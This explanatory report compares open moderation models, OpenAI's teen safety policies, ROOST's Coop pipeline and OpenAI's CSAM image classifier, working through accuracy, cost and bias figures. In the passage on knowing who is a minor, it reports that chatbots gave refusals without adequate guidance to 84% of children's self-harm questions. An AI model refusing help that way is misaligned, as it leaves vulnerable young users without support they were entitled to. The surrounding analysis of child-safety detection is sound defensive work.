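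In OpenAI's test with several policies at once, both safeguard models beat gpt-5-thinking, but in the outside tests general models mostly did better. Some of these comparisons are uneven, because GPT-5.5 is newer than gpt-5-thinking and plain gpt-oss-120b is much larger than the 20b safeguard model it beat. But neither age nor size explains the result for GPT-5-mini, a smaller relative of gpt-5-thinking that caught 88% of the improper assignments.

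The difference more likely comes from the test material. OpenAI trained its Safety Reasoner approach on content-moderation decisions and tested the results internally, possibly on similar policies. The outside researchers tested the models on policies with dozens of linked rules, or on harms that moderation policies seldom cover. The 120b model's exact-match scores of 46.3% in OpenAI's test and 46.5% on separate rules asked about one at a time can't be compared, because the number of policies in OpenAI's test is unknown.

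A forum with a few short rules about cheating is closer to OpenAI's conditions than to ByteDance's hardest policies, so while its policy stays short, it can reasonably expect results nearer the top of the range.

### Choosing a model for each decision

ROOST addressed this choice in October 2026 with a guide called *Choosing and Routing Open Safety Models*. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) lists the guide's four questions about any model: how accurate it is on the platform's own policy, what it costs at the platform's scale, how fast it runs, and how easily the platform can steer it when the policy changes. The guide then covers when to pass a case from a small model to a larger one, and when a single model is enough.

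The guide's example of a fast model is PolicyLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from the company Musubi. Like gpt-oss-safeguard, it reads the platform's policy, but it writes no reasoning and scores several categories from 0 to 1 in a single pass, which makes it fast enough for live chat. A platform can also adjust the score threshold, which it can't do with gpt-oss-safeguard. Musubi published the guide jointly with ROOST, so the recommendation comes partly from the seller. The announcement gives no accuracy figures.

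The two models could work well together, with PolicyLM screening messages for gpt-oss-safeguard. Suppose the forum has 16 rules and adds a live chat with 100,000 messages a day. Checking every message against every rule with gpt-oss-safeguard would take 1.6 million calls. At the speed and price that Waibl and colleagues measured for short requests, running those calls one after another would take more than nine days and cost about $126 for each day of chat. If PolicyLM instead passed on only 3% of the messages, and its scores were used to pick the two rules each was most likely to break, gpt-oss-safeguard would need only 6,000 calls, which would take under an hour and cost about 50 cents. As in OpenAI's own two-stage system, the second model could not catch violations that the first one missed.

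For common harms with stable definitions, a classifier with fixed categories such as Qwen3Guard may be faster and more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. For images, which gpt-oss-safeguard can't read, one option is Shieldstral. Ponak describes it in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* as an open-weight classifier with 3 billion parameters. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator, with 4 billion parameters, also handles images and accepts custom policies. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) report in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* that it judges a text under a custom policy in about 33 milliseconds, but they developed the model themselves, and their main results don't compare it with gpt-oss-safeguard.

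No published benchmark can measure a model's accuracy on the platform's own policy, which is the guide's first question. The forum would have to label some of its own past posts and run the candidate models on them. A hundred real violations would be enough to distinguish a model that catches 90% of them from one that catches 70%, but not from one that catches 85%. The forum would also need at least as many harmless posts, including plenty of complaints about cheaters, to measure how often each model wrongly flags them.

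## Use in protecting children and teenagers

A platform with young users needs to judge whether text is suitable for teenagers, which gpt-oss-safeguard can do if given a written definition of "suitable". The platform also needs to find images of child sexual abuse, which gpt-oss-safeguard can't do because it reads only text. OpenAI has worked with ROOST on both problems, through the teen policies of March 2026 and the image classifier of November. OpenAI released test results for the classifier but not for the policies.

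### The teen policies

Developers often struggle to turn a goal such as protecting teenagers into rules precise enough for a model to apply, OpenAI wrote when it released the policies, and they end up with gaps or with filters that block too much. The release has six policies:

- graphic violent content
- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals and behaviours
- dangerous activities and challenges
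- romantic or violent roleplay
- age-restricted goods and services

Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families, and everyone.ai, which works on AI and children, advised OpenAI on what the policies should cover, how to structure the prompts and which edge cases to consider. OpenAI published the policies through the ROOST Model Community, where other people can suggest changes or add their own. OpenAI called its policies a starting point and said they did not reflect the full extent of its internal rules.

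The policy on age-restricted goods could prohibit seeking, offering or explaining a way around an age check, while allowing health information and help with quitting. (This wording is illustrative, not OpenAI's.) If the gaming forum used this policy, gpt-oss-safeguard should pass the question "What does vaping do to your lungs?" and flag "Which sites sell vapes without asking for ID?" A post such as "My brother is 14 and the shop on our road sells him vapes. What do I do?" would be harder to classify, because it mentions a minor, a product and a seller, but its author wants help. The forum would benefit from including a similar post among the policy's labelled examples.

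### Knowing who is a minor

A third question, "What's the best vape for under $20?", is acceptable from an adult but not from a 15-year-old. The text is the same, so the model can treat them differently only if the forum supplies the user's age or chooses the policy based on the account. A forum that doesn't know its users' ages can apply the teen policy to everyone, which restricts adults, or to nobody.

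Asking for a date of birth only partly solves this problem, because some teenagers may lie. Suppose three in ten of the forum's teenage users claimed to be adults when they signed up, and the filter catches 90% of violations on the accounts it covers. If the violations are spread evenly, the filter catches 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, of those involving teenagers. OpenAI has built age prediction and parental controls for its own products, but the March release contains only policies and test data.

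A test of chatbots gives some idea of how much age information can matter. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) gave 13 language models 500 questions that a child aged 7 to 11 might ask, and had another model score the answers from 1 to 5. The average score rose by 0.89 points when the wording hinted that a child was asking, and by 1.67 when the instructions stated the age range. The gain may not be the same size for gpt-oss-safeguard, because the test concerned younger children and the models were writing answers rather than classifying posts. While collecting material, the researchers also noticed that many questions relevant to children contain no obvious sign that a child is speaking, which would be just as true of posts on a forum.

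In the same test, when the models had no sign of the user's age, 84% of their answers to questions about self-harm were refusals without adequate guidance. A filter for harmful text would not catch these refusals, because nothing in them is graphic or dangerous. everyone.ai has written its own initial policy on chatbot behavior, which covers risks such as exclusivity and overreliance that the six content policies don't address by name. The six also don't include a separate policy on grooming, which is the obvious gap to test next given the earlier results for explicit requests about harming minors.

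### How accurate are the policies?

Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the introduction to its *Teen Safety Policy Pack*, the repository that holds the policies, gives accuracy figures. The repository includes a validation dataset for each policy, which developers can use to measure accuracy themselves. OpenAI advises them to run the dataset before using an edited prompt.

If the forum changes the rules, for example by making it a violation to recommend a vape brand, some of the labels in the datasets will be wrong, and the forum has to correct them before the score is meaningful. It would also need posts in its own users' slang.

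Research on other models shows why a specialised policy might help. *Child Safety in Generative AI* (2026) tested three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's family of safety classifiers, on requests a student might make. The classifiers caught only 48% to 51% of the unsafe requests. Two versions allowed a request for a way to cheat in a maths test using AI, which a school would want to block even though it resembles none of the usual harms. A school could write a rule against cheating into a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard, but it is unknown how many such requests the model would then catch.

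### An image's path through Coop

Screening images requires different tools. The category for sexual content involving minors in OpenAI's free Moderation API also covers only text, and OpenAI's developer guide *Build with child safety in mind* warns that the service does not replace dedicated detection of child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

Suppose someone uploads a picture to the gaming forum, which runs Coop on its own servers.

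1. **Hash matching.** The software checks the picture's fingerprint, which survives resizing and compression, against a list of known abusive images. The forum needs both the matching software and access to a list, such as the one from NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of CSAM.
2. **Classifier.** If nothing matches, a classifier estimates how likely the picture is to show abuse. Coop connects to classifiers from Google and OpenAI.
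3. **Human review.** A suspicious picture goes into a queue, where a trained reviewer decides what it shows. Coop keeps a record of the decision and has features that reduce reviewers' exposure to disturbing material.
4. **Report.** If the reviewer confirms abuse, the forum reports it to NCMEC from inside Coop. OpenAI's guide recommends including as much information as possible to help identify the suspect.

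Without the last two steps, a classifier would leave the forum with many suspected cases and no safe way to handle them. Coop supplies those steps, which are the part a developer without a safety team is least likely to have built.

### Who uses Coop

Coop began as Cove, a startup's hosted moderation product. ROOST bought the technology in July 2025 and spent several months rebuilding it so that organisations could run it themselves. A first version came out in February 2026. Version 1.0 followed in June with new hash-matching features.

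Most of the public evidence of uptake comes from ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026). ROOST lists independent newsrooms, fan communities, chat apps and nonprofits among the users, but names only Notion, a large software company that had already used Cove. An unnamed organisation with tens of millions of users told ROOST that switching to Coop had cut its safety team's costs by about 95%. An unnamed social platform with a small team said Coop had helped it catch threats to children that it had been missing.

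The second account is closer to what ROOST set out to do, but it gives no figures. The 95% saving is hard to interpret without knowing what the organisation paid before, or whether the saving accounts for the staff who maintain the new system. ROOST can't count all of Coop's users because anyone can install it without telling ROOST. More than 50 people have contributed code, documentation, bug reports or reviews, so the software at least has a community around it.

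Coop has passed one outside review, by the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which added it on 9 November 2026 to a registry of open technology for governments, UN agencies and funders. The alliance checked things like licensing, documentation and privacy, so its approval is not evidence of how much abuse Coop helps platforms find.

More small providers filing useful reports with NCMEC would be a better sign. But ROOST points out that report counts depend on how much abuse platforms detect and report, so they can rise while the amount of abuse stays the same.

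### OpenAI's image classifier

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* describes how the company checked uploads to its own products using hash matching and a classifier from the child-safety nonprofit Thorn. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced its own classifier in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, along with guidance for developers and support for police investigators.

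Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, whose authors include ROOST staff, describes two ways to build a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images. Developers can train it on real abuse images, or they can avoid handling illegal material by combining a nudity detector with an age estimator. The combination can miss abuse when the child's face is out of view or the nudity isn't explicit. OpenAI trained its model on restricted data from past cases, with NCMEC's help. The model also gives a separate signal for images that AI may have generated.

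OpenAI has not released the classifier's weights, and it approves only organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST says Coop is the only free tool that does both. Withholding the weights is easy to defend, because they would help abusers find images that evade the classifier. But the forum has to send images off its own servers for checking, and it depends on OpenAI to keep the service running. Smyte's customers lost a similar service when Twitter bought the company in 2018.

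### Fewer flags for the same abuse

OpenAI compared the classifier with its existing tool on images users had uploaded. It estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). OpenAI also said that an image flagged by the classifier was about twice as likely to show abuse as one flagged by the existing tool.

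The 48% drop in flags and the near-doubling of precision are the same result. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 of them showed abuse, its precision was 20%. If the new tool flags 520 and finds the same 200, its precision is 200 ÷ 520, or about 38%. Whatever the starting numbers, cutting flags by 48% without losing any abusive images multiplies precision by 1 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.92.

The gain would matter a great deal to reviewers, who would look at about half as many pictures to find the same abuse. But the comparison doesn't measure how much abuse both tools missed. For example, if the old tool found only 200 of 400 abusive images, the new one also found only 200.

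Three companies also tested the classifier early, and Newsroom America gives one figure from each:

| Company | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal, which hosts image-generating models | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Precision at a strict threshold |
| invideo AI, a video-making service | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often a flag led to enforcement |
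| SafetyKit, a moderation company | The classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall for one kind of image |

The three companies' results are not directly comparable. A platform may want more evidence before it bans someone, so a ban rate of 25% doesn't mean that the other 75% of flags were wrong. fal's figure leaves out abusive images that the classifier missed or flagged with less confidence. SafetyKit's result covers drawings and animations, so it doesn't measure recall on photographs.

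### Whom the classifier misses

The model card breaks the results down by the estimated age, race and sex of the people in the images. Rodriguez and colleagues reported in their assessment of the card that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images of people tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups.

The classifier would miss 387 of every 1,000 abusive images tagged as Black, about 2.5 to 4 times as many as the 97 to 155 it would miss per 1,000 from other groups. If the test images resemble those on real platforms, abuse of Black children is much more likely to go undetected.

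Rodriguez and colleagues don't identify a cause. The training data may have contained too few such images, which OpenAI would struggle to fix alone because other organisations supply its data. The racial tags are also a crude guide to what a person looks like, which US racial categories don't measure. A platform could lower its threshold to catch more of the missed images, but it would then have to review more harmless pictures of people of all races.

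No other developer has published a model card for a competing classifier, so there is no way to tell whether one would be fairer. The 61.3% figure is therefore a good reason to keep using hash matching and user reports alongside the classifier, rather than to choose a rival whose results are undisclosed.

The card also shows weaker results for the youngest children, who are least able to report abuse themselves, and lists no tests on video. A forum that accepts video needs another tool, and OpenAI's guide lists video classifiers from Google and Thorn.

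### When abuse is rare

OpenAI devotes a section of the model card to why precision can differ so much between real traffic and tests. The difference is likely to be larger for CSAM than for ordinary rule-breaking, because abusive images are usually rarer. The table shows what would happen with a million images if a classifier caught 90% of abusive images and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless ones.

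| Share of images that show abuse | Abusive images flagged | Harmless images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 450,000 | 500 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

For the last row, a reviewer who spends ten seconds on each picture would need almost three hours to find nine abusive images. Many of the other thousand images might be family beach photographs, so banning users automatically would be indefensible.

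For the same reason, the gaming forum shouldn't expect fal's 72%. People who want to create abuse images have a reason to seek out an image generator, so abuse may be far more common there than on a forum full of screenshots. fal also counted only high-confidence flags. The forum could shorten its review queue with a similarly strict threshold, but it would miss more abuse. A short trial on its own traffic would show how many reviewers it needs, but not how much abuse the classifier missed.

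### Independent testing

The most detailed published assessment of the model card comes from Rodriguez and colleagues, who include ROOST's president and its head of product. ROOST receives funding from OpenAI, and it also has a stake in the result because it gains users for Coop if the classifier succeeds. Rodriguez and colleagues had not run the classifier on a separate set of images.

ROOST's planned study of CSAM detection tools could help fill this gap. OpenAI's model card calls for shared, independent benchmarks, and ROOST says it hopes to work with OpenAI and others on the research. The study will need some cooperation from companies, because a company that sells access to a classifier can refuse to let anyone test it.

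A fair comparison would run every tool on the same child sexual abuse images. Possessing them is a crime in most countries, so the test would have to take place at an organisation that can lawfully hold them. NCMEC is an obvious candidate, but OpenAI trained its classifier on material from NCMEC cases. Test images from the same source could favour OpenAI's tool over one trained on, for example, the British Child Abuse Image Database, even if the researchers removed every image OpenAI had used.
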